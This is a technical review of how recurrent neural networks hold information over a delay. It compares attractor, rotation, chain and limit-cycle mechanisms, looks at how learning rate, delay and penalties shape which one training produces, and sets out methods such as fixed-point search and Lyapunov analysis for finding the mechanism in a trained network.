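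A two-unit network changed its mechanism twice during this process. It first formed an approximate line attractor. Then one direction started to feed the other, as the difference feeds the sum in the two-unit chain. Finally, the eigenvalues became complex and the state began to rotate along a stretched ellipse. The stimulus enters along the ellipse's short axis and grows as it rotates towards the long axis. Noise from before the stimulus has rotated farther by the time of the decision, so it interferes less along the direction the decoder uses.

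The network followed almost the same course when Ritter and Chadwick trained it by backpropagation through time on squared error. Rotation also appeared with other starting weights and stimulus lengths, except when the stimulus stayed on until the decision with no noise beforehand. In that case, the network kept its line attractor, which is the best way to add up steady evidence.

Larger optimised networks combined a chain with rotation. The stimulus entered through one pattern of activity and then passed through a series of planes, rotating in each. For a decision at time 10, the optimised networks and hand-built chains both stayed close to the theoretical maximum, unlike the attractor network. Adding units improved both but not the attractor network. It also made the chains' activity grow exponentially, while the optimised networks' activity fell.

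Ritter and Chadwick also included the Legendre Memory Unit (LMU), a linear network from machine learning. Its designers chose the weights so that the state holds the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the recent input. The LMU also rotates, but for a delay of 50 the optimised networks achieved a higher signal-to-noise ratio, even though noise entered all of their units and only one of the LMU's.

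The differences come from how each network weights past input. An ideal decoder would use only the input from the moment of the stimulus. An attractor weights noise from all times equally, and a chain gives weight to a broad period around the stimulus. Rotations at several frequencies can combine to pick out a narrow period, much as the waves in Qian and Pehlevan's oscillating network combine into a narrow burst.

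### Why the two results are compatible

The two studies define success differently:

| | Qian and Pehlevan | Ritter and Chadwick |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the input | Free | Fixed |
| Readout | Fixed length; output must equal the stimulus | Any weights; must only tell the stimuli apart |
| Noise | Absolute error in the output | Noise relative to the signal |
| Activity | Main cost to minimise | Penalty in some runs |

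Suppose a network amplifies a signal tenfold on its way to the readout. If the input is fixed at 1, as in Ritter and Chadwick's study, the signal reaches 10. Noise that enters late in the delay grows much less, so amplification improves the signal-to-noise ratio. If the output is fixed at 1, as in Qian and Pehlevan's study, the signal must start at 0.1. The network uses less activity, but early noise still grows tenfold, so the error is larger. Qian and Pehlevan point out that amplification can be the best strategy when the goal is a high signal-to-noise ratio.

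Their trade-off still applies to Ritter and Chadwick's networks. If neither the input nor the output has a fixed size, the same argument gives

SNR ≤ E_delay / (σ²τ²)

where E_delay is the activity cost of the difference between the two responses, counted only during the delay. For σ = 1 and a delay of 30, a perfect line attractor that holds a difference of 1 has an activity cost of 30 and a ratio of 1/30, which is exactly on this limit. Any network with a ratio of 1 needs an activity cost of at least 900. A larger network can improve its ratio and use less activity at the same time only if the smaller one was using more than the limit required.

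Whether an attractor uses more activity than a rotating network also depends on how long the activity is counted. Ritter and Chadwick's attractor has a time constant of 10,000. If it holds a difference of 1, its squared activity adds up to about 10 by a decision at time 10, but to about 5,000 by the time the activity has faded.

The two problems are mathematically almost the same. If noise has been entering the network since long before the stimulus and activity isn't penalised, then reversing every connection and swapping the input and readout weights turns minimising activity into maximising the signal-to-noise ratio. The bound also applies to this ratio. If the noise has strength 1 and the two inputs differ by 1, the ratio can't exceed N/τ, which is 3.3 for 100 units and a delay of 30. With perpendicular modes it can't exceed 1/(eτ), or 0.012. This explains why chains and rotations perform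 well in both studies. The quietest network and the one with the clearest signal are generally different, because one is the other with its connections reversed.

### Objections, and a memory that moves before it settles

Three referees for *eLife* objected that Ritter and Chadwick had compared rotation with an unusually weak kind of attractor. Many nonlinear attractors resist noise better, including the pair of point attractors a nonlinear network could use for two stimuli. The referees also noted that Ritter and Chadwick had optimised the rotating network but set some of the attractor's and the chain's parameters by hand.

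Ritter and Chadwick derived a maximum signal-to-noise ratio that also applies to nonlinear networks, and their optimised networks came close to it. This is good evidence that these networks resist noise nearly as well as any network could. It doesn't show that a nonlinear attractor would perform worse, so the general claim that attractors are highly susceptible to noise is too strong.

One referee objected that the paper never defines "rotational". Complex eigenvalues can't distinguish rotation from non-normal amplification, because a network can have both, and the two-unit network passed continuously from one mechanism to the next. The calculations in both papers support this objection. In Ritter and Chadwick's two-unit network, rotation around a circle gives the same ratio as simple decay, whatever its speed. Rotation does better only when the circle becomes an ellipse, which makes the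 network non-normal. Amplification therefore seems essential, and rotation seems to make it more effective. Another referee noted that Sharma and colleagues obtained rotation without noise or penalties on activity.

The referees also asked what would happen if the delay varied. A sharply timed burst is useful only if it is read at the right moment. With 100 units and a delay of 30, the output of Qian and Pehlevan's oscillating network is 1 at time 30 but 0 at times 29.4 and 30.6. The slowly drifting amplitude in Ichikawa and Kaneko's networks is much less sensitive to timing. Ritter and Chadwick partly answer the referees' question, because their two-unit network still rotated when they optimised it for all delays up to 50, but their main comparisons use a fixed decision time.

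Ritter and Chadwick analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember one of eight locations over a delay of about 1.5 seconds. The average activity followed curved paths like those of the rotating networks, and the directions that encoded the location early in the delay were nearly perpendicular to those that encoded it later. The last objection, from one referee, is that a hybrid in which activity moves at first and then settles into an attractor could produce the same pattern.

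Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, had proposed such a hybrid. They optimised attractor networks to remember one of six cues and looked for the best state to start the delay in. When the connections were symmetric, the best starting state resembled the final one. Without this restriction, it was nearly perpendicular to the final state, and the activity changed substantially before settling.

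Two units show why this is useful:

dx₁/dt = 5x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂

The first unit is the attractor and holds its activity indefinitely, while the second decays but feeds the first. A pulse of 1 to the first unit leaves its activity at 1. The same pulse to the second unit eventually raises the first to 5, which makes the stored signal easier to distinguish from noise. Indirect input produces less activity in the first unit only during the first 0.22 units of time, so direct input to the attractor is better only when the network must respond almost immediately.

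In recordings from two monkeys, Stroud and colleagues found that a decoder trained on activity late in the delay worked poorly while the cue was present, then improved over about a second. After that, the code was fairly stable. They also fitted linear networks to the activity, which at first overlapped strongly with the directions that these networks amplified most, as the hybrid predicts, and later shifted towards the most persistent ones.

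The stable late code is evidence against a simple chain, which keeps moving to new patterns. It is weaker evidence against rotation, because one of Ritter and Chadwick's small rotating networks also had a code that changed early in the delay and then stabilized. They found that the hybrid reproduced the turn between early and late directions in their recordings, but that its activity spanned fewer dimensions and its paths looked different. The referee wanted a numerical measure, applied across recording sessions, to separate the two models. Without one, the recordings show that the code changes early in the delay, but not whether it goes on to rotate or settles at an attractor.

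## What decides which mechanism training produces

Ghazizadeh and Ching found four mechanisms in networks that had all learned the same task, so the task alone doesn't determine which mechanism a network uses. The initial weights, the size of the training steps and seemingly minor details of a trial can all affect which one develops.

### Discrete and continuous quantities

Ichikawa and Kaneko attribute the difference to the kind of information being stored. They write that a network trained on only five frequencies (1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 Hz) stores them at separate fixed points instead of in the amplitude of an oscillation. This is plausible because a few items can each have their own basin of attraction, while a continuous range would need a finely tuned line attractor.

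The evidence for the discrete case is a single sentence in the paper's discussion, with no figure, network count or analysis of the fixed points. The sentence cites another study, so it isn't clear whether Ichikawa and Kaneko trained such networks themselves.

Their continuous task didn't strictly require a continuous memory either. The two frequencies in each training pair differed by at least 1, so a network could get practically every pair right by remembering only whether the first frequency was below or above 3. It would then choose the second signal if its frequency was above a cutoff, which would be 2 if the first frequency was below 3 and 4 if it was above 3. For example, when the first frequency is 2.8, the second is either at most 1.8 or at least 3.8, so a cutoff of 2 gives the right answer either way.

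Two point attractors would therefore have been enough for the training task. But the amplitude of the trained network's oscillations varied smoothly with the first frequency, so the network stored much more than one bit. A possible reason is that even an untrained network responds to different frequencies with graded differences in activity, and gradient descent may preserve these differences more easily than it sorts them into two groups.

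Across other results, the kind of information doesn't reliably predict the mechanism. The networks in *Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* had to remember binary cues and switched between discrete attractors, as Ichikawa and Kaneko's account predicts. But many of Ghazizadeh and Ching's networks used a slow manifold to remember one of two digits. Most of the networks that Ságodi and colleagues examined stored a continuous angle on a slow ring of states, without oscillating. Discrete items may make fixed points more likely, but a continuous quantity doesn't by itself lead to an amplitude code.

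### Two ways to wait

Kurtkaya and colleagues provide much stronger evidence about other factors. Their simplest task, *delayed activation*, has no input. The network starts in a given state, must keep its output at 0 for a delay, and then hold it at 1 for a response period. It only has to track how much time has passed. In their *delayed cue-discrimination* task, the network receives one of two cues for 30 milliseconds and, after the delay, must turn on the matching output for 50 milliseconds, so it must remember one bit as well as track the time.

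In some networks, the state moved through a region of slow points during the waiting period. The output turned on when the state left this region and crossed a boundary, and the state later settled at a fixed point. In others, the state travelled along part of a limit cycle that crossed the same kind of boundary. The state didn't complete the cycle during the trial because the cycle took too long.

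The two mechanisms look alike until the trial ends, so the loss can't favour either. The outcome depends on which solution gradient descent can reach and whether the next training step moves the network away from it.

The size of each training step depends on the *learning rate*, the number that multiplies the gradient before the weights are changed. Kurtkaya and colleagues first varied it in networks of 100 units with connection matrices of rank two. With a delay of 75 milliseconds, a network trained at a learning rate of 1 failed to learn, one trained at 0.01 developed a limit cycle, and one trained at 0.0001 developed a set of slow points.

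The mechanism can also depend on when training stops, because a network can change mechanism during training. One network with a delay of 150 milliseconds had formed a line of slow points by training round 40,000. By round 67,000 the flow around this line had begun to curve, and by round 130,000 the network had a limit cycle.

### Why long delays require small steps

Kurtkaya and colleagues explain the effect of the learning rate with two models that have a single trainable number, r. The slow-point model is

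dx/dt = x² + r

with time measured in units of the time constant. The state starts at x = 0, and the output turns on when x becomes very large, which takes π/(2√r) units of time. A smaller r therefore gives a longer wait. In the limit-cycle model, the state moves around a circle at r turns per unit of time, and the output is on during the second half of each turn. The wait is half a turn, or 1/(2r).

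In both models, if r is too small, the output stays off until the trial ends. A slight change in r then has no effect on the loss, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. The loss also has a sharp corner at the best value of r. The slope doesn't flatten as r approaches this value, so training keeps overshooting. If a step from just above the best value takes r into the region where the gradient is zero, it stays there.

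The *critical learning rate* is the one at which a single step covers this distance:

critical learning rate = distance to the flat region / slope just above the best value

For a delay T and a much shorter response period R, the models give the following results:

| | Slow points | Limit cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Best value of r | π²/(4T²) | 1/(2T) |
| Distance from there to the flat region | π²R/(2T³) | R/(2T²) |
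| Slope just above the best value | 2T²/π² | 2T |
| Critical learning rate | π⁴R/(4T⁵) | R/(4T³) |

Doubling a long delay therefore divides the critical learning rate by 32 for slow points but only by 8 for a limit cycle. These factors come from exponents of 5 and 3 on the delay T, which become 4 and 2 if the response period is as long as the delay.

In the table, the two critical learning rates are equal at a delay of π², or about 10 time constants. The slow-point model can be trained with larger steps at shorter delays, and the limit-cycle model can at longer ones. With a delay of 20 and a response period of 1, the critical rates are about 0.000008 for slow points and 0.00003 for the limit cycle.

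These powers of T depend on how the trainable parameter enters the equation. If training adjusted s = √r instead of r, the critical learning rate for slow points would be π²R/(4T³), with the same power of T as for the limit cycle. Training r seems reasonable, because a small change in a network's weights usually changes the speed at a slow point roughly in proportion. But the exact delay at which the two models' critical learning rates cross means little, since a step in r isn't equivalent between the models.

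### Results from about 80,000 networks

Kurtkaya and colleagues then trained networks with unrestricted connections on cue discrimination, using delays of up to 400 milliseconds and a wide range of learning rates. With short delays and low learning rates, both mechanisms appeared. As either increased, slow points disappeared first, leaving only limit cycles, and eventually no network learned the task. The models predict this order for long delays.

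For each learning rate, the researchers estimated the longest delay that the networks could learn. For limit cycles, the highest usable learning rate was inversely proportional to the delay raised to the power 2.72 ± 0.07, within the predicted range of 2 to 3. Doubling the delay therefore required a learning rate six to seven times smaller. For slow points, the exponent was 4.05 ± 0.10, at the lower end of the predicted range of 4 to 5. The models predict an exponent at the lower end when the delay and response are similar in length, and slow points were most common at delays not much longer than the response period.

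These numbers replace those in Kurtkaya and colleagues' first preprint, which was based on more than 35,000 networks and reported a power of 2.40 for the standard task and 1.57 for a version that required the network to be silent after responding. The lower power suggested that the required silence made long delays easier to learn. In the published version, the power for the task with silence is 2.65 ± 0.23, practically the same as without it.

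Two control experiments support the explanation that the difficulty comes from waiting. Removing the delay and lengthening the response period instead reduced the power to 0.38 ± 0.02, so a long trial isn't difficult to learn in the same way unless the network has to wait. Doubling the units' time constant from 10 to 20 milliseconds left the pattern much the same.

The effect of the learning rate is harder to isolate than that of the delay. Networks with the lowest learning rate trained for 30,000 rounds and those with the highest for 1,000, to compensate for the difference in step size. Since a network can switch from slow points to a limit cycle during training, some of the apparent effect of the learning rate could come from the number of rounds.

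The study also sorted the networks that learned the task into only two categories, based on how repetitive their activity was after the trial. An oscillation with a slowly changing amplitude, like the one in Ichikawa and Kaneko's networks, would probably count as a limit cycle, so the results can't show how often training produces an amplitude code.

### A short silence after the response

In a separate experiment on delayed activation with 1,600 rank-two networks, Kurtkaya and colleagues required some of the networks to return their output to zero for 30 milliseconds after the response. Limit cycles were already more common with longer delays, and this requirement made them much more common. In the unrestricted networks trained on cue discrimination, requiring 50 milliseconds of silence eliminated slow-point solutions.

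This is probably because, after passing the slow points, the state would normally settle at a fixed point on the side of the boundary where the output is on, which the task no longer allows. On a limit cycle, the state returns to the other side without an extra mechanism. According to the preprint, the limit-cycle model can meet the new requirement if the boundary moves so that the output is on for less of each turn. One full turn can then cover the delay, the response and the silence.

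A network could also produce a brief response without a limit cycle. Its state could move slowly through one region, pass quickly through another where the output is on, and settle where the output is off. The absence of such networks among the trained ones is evidence about what gradient descent finds under these conditions, but it doesn't mean that slow points can't produce a brief response.

Experimenters often reward or punish an animal as soon as it responds, without requiring it to stay still afterwards. A modeller might add a silent period to the network version of the task just to keep the output tidy. Kurtkaya and colleagues warn that such choices can make one mechanism look more fundamental than it is.

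The required silence can't explain the oscillations in Ichikawa and Kaneko's networks. Their loss depended on the answer at the end of the second signal, not on any output after it. The networks also didn't have to time a response, since the second signal marked the end of the delay.

### Remembering what and when

In other memory tasks, a demand for timing can make the activity move. In *Multiplexing working memory and time in the trajectories of neural networks*, Zhou, Seay and colleagues (2023) first tested people, who saw one of two shapes and, after a delay, judged whether a second shape matched it. The first shape usually predicted the length of the delay, for example 1 second for a star and 2.2 seconds for a circle. The participants didn't need this information, but their performance changed when the researchers swapped the delays in a fifth of the trials, which suggests they had learned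 when to expect the second shape.

Zhou and colleagues then trained networks of 256 units on three versions of the task, with 17 networks for each:

| What the network had to learn | Typical activity during the delay |
|---|---|
| Whether the two stimuli matched | Nearly constant, with a different level for each cue |
| Whether they matched, and when to expect the second | A different sequence of active units for each cue |
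| Which stimulus followed which interval | Mixed, such as one sequence for both cues followed by constant activity |

In the second version, an additional output had to rise in anticipation of the second stimulus. A sequence specific to each cue is useful here because the active units indicate both the cue and the time since it appeared. In the third version, the identity of the first cue didn't matter. In the example shown, both cues set off the same sequence, and after one second the activity became constant, which was enough to tell a long interval from a short one.

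The division isn't absolute, because some networks that had to remember only the cue also produced sequences. Even when their activity looked constant, a decoder could estimate the cue and elapsed time together fairly well, typically with a correlation above 0.8 between its estimates and the true values, so their states were still moving to some extent.

Networks trained on both memory and timing soon judged matches accurately, while their activity was still either constant or rising and falling steadily. This activity gradually turned into sequences as training continued and the networks' timing improved. As in the networks of Kurtkaya and colleagues, the mechanism depended on when training stopped, even though memory accuracy was already high.

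To see whether these results depended on other settings, Zhou and colleagues trained 366 networks with different learning rates, noise levels, initial weights and penalties on activity, among other changes. In almost every case, adding the timing output spread the activity during the delay over more dimensions.

The exception was changing the activation function from ReLU to softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. With softplus, activity stayed close to two-dimensional in all three tasks, and the networks tracked time with steadily changing activity. They also learned less well, so it is unclear whether softplus favours this mechanism directly or prevents training from progressing far enough to produce sequences.

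Noise during training affected which connections the sequences relied on. At the standard noise level, deleting all connections between excitatory units ruined performance. Networks trained on memory and timing with ten times as much noise were still correct more than 90 per cent of the time after the same deletion. They relied mainly on inhibition, which silenced most units while letting the next ones in the sequence become active.

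Zhou and colleagues note that Orhan and Ma (2019) also found sequences in networks with asymmetric recurrent connections. In a linear network, connections of equal strength in both directions rule out rotation and hidden chains, so training must make the connections asymmetric enough before the network can use these mechanisms.

### Fixed and variable delays

The animal experiments that Zhou and colleagues discuss gave conflicting results on whether variable delays favour constant activity. They might, because constant activity lets the same readout work whenever the delay ends. In one experiment, activity in a premotor area kept changing when the delay was fixed and was more stable when it was random. In another, activity in the prefrontal cortex was more sequential with random delays. The studies recorded from different areas, so delay variability may not explain the difference between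 their results.

Ichikawa and Kaneko's networks oscillated even though their training delays varied somewhat. A slowly drifting amplitude can tolerate that variation, but a much wider range of delays would be a harder test, because the network might have to compensate for the elapsed time when it compared the signals.

### Penalties that favour attractors

A penalty added to the loss can also influence the mechanism. A penalty on the size of the activity can make fixed points disappear, as in Qian and Pehlevan's nonlinear networks. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, instead penalised changes in activity from one time step to the next:

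penalty = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_i (x_i[t] − x_i[t−1])²

Here T is the number of time steps, and the sum over i covers a chosen subset of the units, usually half. The penalty is zero at a fixed point. For a slow circular oscillation, it is roughly proportional to the squared amplitude times the squared frequency, so slowing the rotation reduces the penalty but does not eliminate it.

This penalty was tested on a task in which two channels deliver pulses and the network must indicate which delivered more. The networks started with unusually strong connections, which make training difficult. None of the 20 networks trained without the penalty learned the task in 30,000 rounds, while 14 of 20 learned it with the penalty. The penalty greatly improved learning, but this doesn't show that it turns a moving memory into an attractor, because the networks trained without it never acquired a working memory to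 compare.

Another experiment is more direct. After showing a network a brief cue, Haputhanthri and colleagues used a form of the penalty to change the weights at each moment so that the activity would stay where it was:

ΔW_ij = −λ (r_i[t] − r_i[t−Δt]) r_j[t−Δt]

Here r_i and r_j are the activities of the receiving and sending units, and λ sets the size of the change. The rule weakens the receiving unit's input from active units when the receiving unit's activity is rising, and strengthens that input when its activity is falling. One network learned a separate fixed point for each of 25 cues, and the points became attracting after as few as 12 rounds of training.

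Training can also produce nearly motionless states without this penalty. In the *delayed addition* task, one channel carries a stream of random numbers and a second marks two of them. The network must report their sum at the end. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained 100 networks with rank-one connection matrices, and 97 learned the task. These networks formed a nearly flat region that acted as an approximate line attractor for values from 0 to 2, and their accuracy rose as this region grew. About a fifth had only one fixed point during and after this growth, so the useful change was often slower dynamics rather than new fixed points.

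A rank-one network can't store a value in a rotation because its recurrent activity has only one dimension. But networks without this restriction also formed lines or planes of slow points on the same task, which is further evidence that storing a continuous quantity needn't lead to oscillations. The required output may be part of the reason, since the output in delayed addition must reflect the stored quantity itself, while in Ichikawa and Kaneko's task the network only has to choose between two signals.

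A stronger intervention, *manifold attractor regularisation*, builds memory into selected units. In the networks that use it, each unit multiplies its previous activity by a trainable number A_ii, then adds a constant h_i and input from other units. The penalty pushes A_ii towards 1 and the constant and incoming weights towards 0. The unit then approximately follows

x_i[t] = x_i[t−1]

and holds whatever value it has. When Haputhanthri and colleagues gave some units these properties before training, the long initial period without progress on delayed addition disappeared. Only these units retained both numbers for the whole trial.

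*Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) uses the same method and shows that, as the penalty becomes very strong, this part of the network leaves small displacements unchanged. Error signals can then travel back through the delay without shrinking or growing, which avoids the vanishing gradients that occur at ordinary point attractors. The penalty therefore favours a continuous attractor and makes it easier to learn.

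### How training acquires a slow mode

Linear networks make it easier to see how a mechanism develops. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of networks that learn to sum a random input over time. If the initial connections are weak, the theory can describe learning by tracking a single eigenvalue that separates from the rest.

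The memory lasts only if this eigenvalue gets close to the boundary between decay and growth. If we ignore the leak, an eigenvalue λ just below 1 gives a time constant of 1/(1 − λ), so an increase from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the memory last ten times as long. The same small step in the weights therefore changes the memory's duration much more near the end of training than at the beginning.

When Bordelon and colleagues trained the networks to respond with a damped oscillation, learning instead followed a pair of complex eigenvalues, which produce rotation. In both cases the training target determined the mechanism because it specified how the output should respond to past inputs. Ichikawa and Kaneko's task constrains activity during the delay much less, so a theory of that case would also have to explain why training produces one adequate solution rather than another.

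### Which factors researchers have isolated

The evidence is strongest where researchers changed one setting and trained many networks under otherwise similar conditions:

| Factor | Effect on the mechanism | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Silence after the response | Limit cycles replace slow points | The trial became slightly longer |
| Longer delay | Limit cycles become more common | The trial became longer |
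| Higher learning rate | Limit cycles become more common, then learning fails | The number of training rounds |
| Additional timing output | Sequences replace constant activity | The loss included a second output |
| Softplus instead of ReLU | Steady changes replace sequences | The networks learned less well |

The first three rows come from Kurtkaya and colleagues and the last two from Zhou and colleagues. The longer trial is unlikely to explain the effect of the required silence, because most of the networks had the same short delays in both versions, and slow points disappeared even at those delays. The effects also depend on one another. For example, a learning rate that allows slow points at a delay of 50 milliseconds may allow only limit cycles at 200 milliseconds.

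The evidence on delay variability in animals is only correlational, as is the evidence linking flat regions to accuracy in delayed addition. The contrast between discrete and continuous quantities is the factor most relevant to the amplitude code but the least well tested. Studies of discrete and continuous quantities also differed in their architectures, outputs and training methods. To isolate the contrast's effect, researchers would need to train many copies of Ichikawa and Kaneko's network on 2, 5 and 20 frequencies, and then on a continuous range, while keeping the delays, the learning rate and the smallest difference between frequencies as similar as possible.

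## How to tell which mechanism a trained network uses

Researchers can't tell which mechanism a network uses from its score on a task. But if they have the weights, they can start the network in any state, run it for as long as necessary and repeat a trial exactly. A sensible first step is to find the network's fixed points, the states in which its activity can stop changing.

### Searching for fixed and slow points

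Sussillo and Barak search for fixed points by minimising

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

where F(x) is the velocity dx/dt at the state x. This function is half the squared speed, so it is zero only at a fixed point. The researcher records states from ordinary trials and uses each as a starting point for an optimiser, which adjusts x, not the weights, to make q as small as possible. If an input stays on during the delay, F must include it, because a constant input can move or remove fixed points.

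Minimising q finds stable fixed points, fixed points that repel the state in every direction, and *saddles*, which attract the state from most directions and repel it along a few. Running the network forwards would find only the first kind, and running it backwards only the second. In their network with three switches, Sussillo and Barak started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors that held the memories, 16 were saddles that repelled the state along one direction, and two repelled it along four. As they made an input pulse stronger, the state passed closer to a saddle until it crossed to another attractor.

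The optimiser may also stop where q is small but not zero, and the researcher must then decide whether to count the point as fixed. Sussillo and Barak set a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰ for fixed points in two of their networks and accepted slow points with q up to 10⁻⁴ in a third. The speed is √(2q), so a state with q = 10⁻⁴ moves at 0.014 and would travel 0.42 in 30 units of time at constant speed.

Points that aren't fixed can fall below even a strict threshold on q. In Sussillo and Barak's two-unit example of a slow point, the minimum of q is a²/4 and the state takes about 2π/√a units of time to pass the point. If a is 0.00001, the minimum of q is 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is below the cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026). The state would take about 2,000 units of time to pass, so the point would look fixed in a trial of 30 units.

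Thresholds on q from different papers aren't directly comparable. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) defines q as the squared movement in one time step, averaged over the units. For 256 units and steps of length 1, a threshold on this average is 128 times as loose as the same threshold on Sussillo and Barak's q. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) instead keeps the 100 slowest of about 1,000 candidates, however fast they move.

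A better criterion compares the movement at the point with the effects that the researcher wants to explain. Near a slow point x_s, a small displacement δx changes at the rate

dδx/dt = A δx + F(x_s)

where A is the Jacobian at x_s. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) accepts a point if the constant drift is much smaller than the linear term. The eigenvalues of A then describe the nearby motion well, whether or not an exact fixed point exists.

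In the network that Sussillo and Barak trained to average the last two input pulses, two eigenvalues were near zero at every slow point, one for each stored value. As a check, they replaced the network with a patchwork of linear systems, one for each of 2,000 slow points. The patchwork stored a new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067 relative to the real network, and moved the previous value into its new role as the older of the two with an error of 0.074.

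They also added small random numbers to the weights. The speed rose across the whole surface of slow points, and a new fixed point appeared away from it, but the network's mean squared error stayed below 0.01. The number of exact fixed points was therefore a poor guide to how well the memory worked.

A search for fixed points is least informative when the activity stays away from all of them. In *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), networks learned to imitate a switch with a periodic rule. After training, each network had one unstable fixed point for each input symbol, while its hidden states formed two rings. *Kinetic energy in random recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that the fixed points and the activity of random networks occupy separate shells of the state space.

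An unstable fixed point inside a loop still provides information about the motion near it. In the worked example of an amplitude code, the eigenvalues at the centre give the rotation speed and an initial growth rate of 0.01. Starting from an amplitude of 0.5, the linear equation gives 0.67 after 30 units of time, close to the true 0.61. After 200 units it gives 3.7, while the true amplitude is 0.97, because it leaves out the term that stops the growth.

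*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) restores such terms by fitting polynomial equations to the motion on a *spectral submanifold*, a low-dimensional attracting surface that extends from a steady state. The equation dr/dt = εr(1 − r²) in the worked example is a simple model of this kind.

### Extending the delay

The next test is to present many different first inputs, withhold the second, and run the network without noise for ten or a hundred times the trained delay. If the trajectories stay at separate points or on separate loops, the network can hold the items indefinitely. If they converge to one point, the memory is temporary. If they all join one loop, any information in the amplitude is lost.

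Two trajectories can follow the same loop and still be far apart at every moment. For example, two states half a turn apart on a circle of radius 1 are always 2 apart. To tell whether trajectories have joined the same loop, the researcher should therefore compare each state with the nearest point on the other trajectory's latest turn. In the worked example, the trajectories that start at amplitudes 0.2 and 0.5 come within 0.05 of each other after about 262 units of time and within 0.005 after about 382. Because the merging time depends on the threshold, the rate at which the gap shrinks is more useful to report.

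A long run shows only that a memory lasts at least that long, and a loop that repeats several times may still be unstable. *Dynamical mean-field theory of latching Potts networks* (2026) studies activity that alternates between two stored patterns. Some of its limit cycles are unstable, so the alternation eventually stops. The Floquet multipliers, which measure how much small deviations grow or shrink on each turn of the loop, help predict how many switches occur before then. If a deviation of 0.001 grows by half on every turn, it takes about 15 turns to reach 0.5.

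Computing the multipliers can settle the question without a longer run. When a network's input is constant, one multiplier of a cycle is always exactly 1, because a displacement along the cycle returns unchanged after a full turn. The cycle's stability therefore depends on the other multipliers.

A rhythmic input can also produce a loop in the activity of a network that doesn't oscillate on its own. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) proves that if a network shrinks the difference between any two states, a periodic input drives it to the same limit cycle from every starting state. The cycle therefore retains no information about the starting state. Removing the rhythmic input shows whether the network can oscillate without it.

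The simulation must also use the time step from training, because the step can determine whether a nearly neutral oscillation grows or shrinks. Ichikawa and Kaneko used a step of 0.25, though they say this value is not essential to their results. In the exact solution, the two-unit oscillator with eigenvalues −0.02 ± 0.5i loses 45 per cent of its amplitude over 30 units of time. With the same simple stepping method and a step of 0.25, its amplitude instead grows by 40 per cent. A researcher who changed the step after training could therefore find a different mechanism from the one the network learned.

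For networks with connection matrices of rank two, a map of the dynamics can replace running the network long past the end of the trial. Kurtkaya and colleagues plotted the direction and speed of motion at every point of the plane that contains the recurrent activity, which shows where a trajectory will go after the trial. They also note that such a test may be impossible in a brain, where the effective connections can change at the start and end of a trial. A slow-point mechanism and a limit cycle could then be indistinguishable in practice.

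### Following small displacements along the path

A fixed-point search describes the dynamics near rest, but a moving memory depends on how displacements change along its path. The researcher calculates the Jacobian A_k at each time step k, including the leak, and multiplies the steps in order:

M = (I + Δt A_n) … (I + Δt A_2)(I + Δt A_1)

The matrix M turns a small displacement at the start of the delay into the displacement at the end. Its *singular values* are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular displacements. A singular value s over a delay T gives the finite-time growth rate

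growth rate = ln(s)/T

The singular values of the separate steps can't replace those of the product. *Advantages of biologically-inspired adaptive neural activation in RNNs during learning* (2020) points out that the directions one step stretches generally don't line up with those the next step stretches.

*Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes how the product becomes numerically unreliable over long runs. If one displacement decays at a rate of 0.02 and another at 1, the second is about 10¹⁶ times smaller than the first after 38 units of time, and ordinary computer arithmetic loses it to rounding.

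The usual remedy is *QR decomposition*. The researcher follows a set of perpendicular displacements, makes them perpendicular again before they line up, and records how much each has grown. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020) does this at every step, over 100 steps and ten input sequences. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) explains that researchers can do it less often, as long as the calculation stays accurate.

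QR decomposition gives the correct long-run rates, but it can miss temporary growth. In the earlier two-unit network in which the second unit drives the first with strength 10, a small push can grow 3.7-fold in one unit of time. If the calculation starts with one displacement along each unit, it gives a growth rate of −1 for both and misses the amplification. For a delay short enough to keep the arithmetic accurate, the singular values of M are the better measure.

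An amplitude code should have two growth rates near zero, one for the phase and one for the amplitude, and the others should be clearly negative. A line attractor or a limit cycle has only one growth rate of zero.

The growth rate for the amplitude doesn't reveal that the memory will fade, however. In the worked example, a small change in the starting amplitude has grown or shrunk after time t by the factor

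(r(t)/r(0))³ e^(−2εt)

Over a delay of 30, a change to an amplitude of 0.2 grows by 29 per cent, and a change to an amplitude of 0.5 grows by 2 per cent. The differences shrink only closer to the limit cycle, at a rate that approaches 0.02. A researcher who looked only at the trained delay would conclude that the dynamics keep the items apart.

### Pushing the state

Growth rates apply only to very small displacements, so the next step is to push the state by realistic amounts and let the network continue. The velocity F(x) gives the direction along the path. Comparing states at the same phase after slightly different inputs gives the direction that carries the memory, and the matrix M gives the directions that the network stretches most.

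Random pushes can miss the directions in which a large network is most sensitive, because very little of each push falls in any one direction. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, shows this in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies images. In the most sensitive direction, a push typically grew to 3.2 times its size, and in one case to 74 times. Pushing the state in that direction confirmed the growth. Random pushes shrank to about 7 per cent of their size in one step, which wrongly suggested that the network strongly damped pushes in every direction.

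The state returns to a point attractor after a small push, but a large push can move it into another item's basin.

The exact direction matters too. On a limit cycle, a push that looks perpendicular to the path can have a lasting effect on the timing. Suppose that larger loops turn more slowly in the worked example:

dθ/dt = ω₀ + 0.05(1 − r²)

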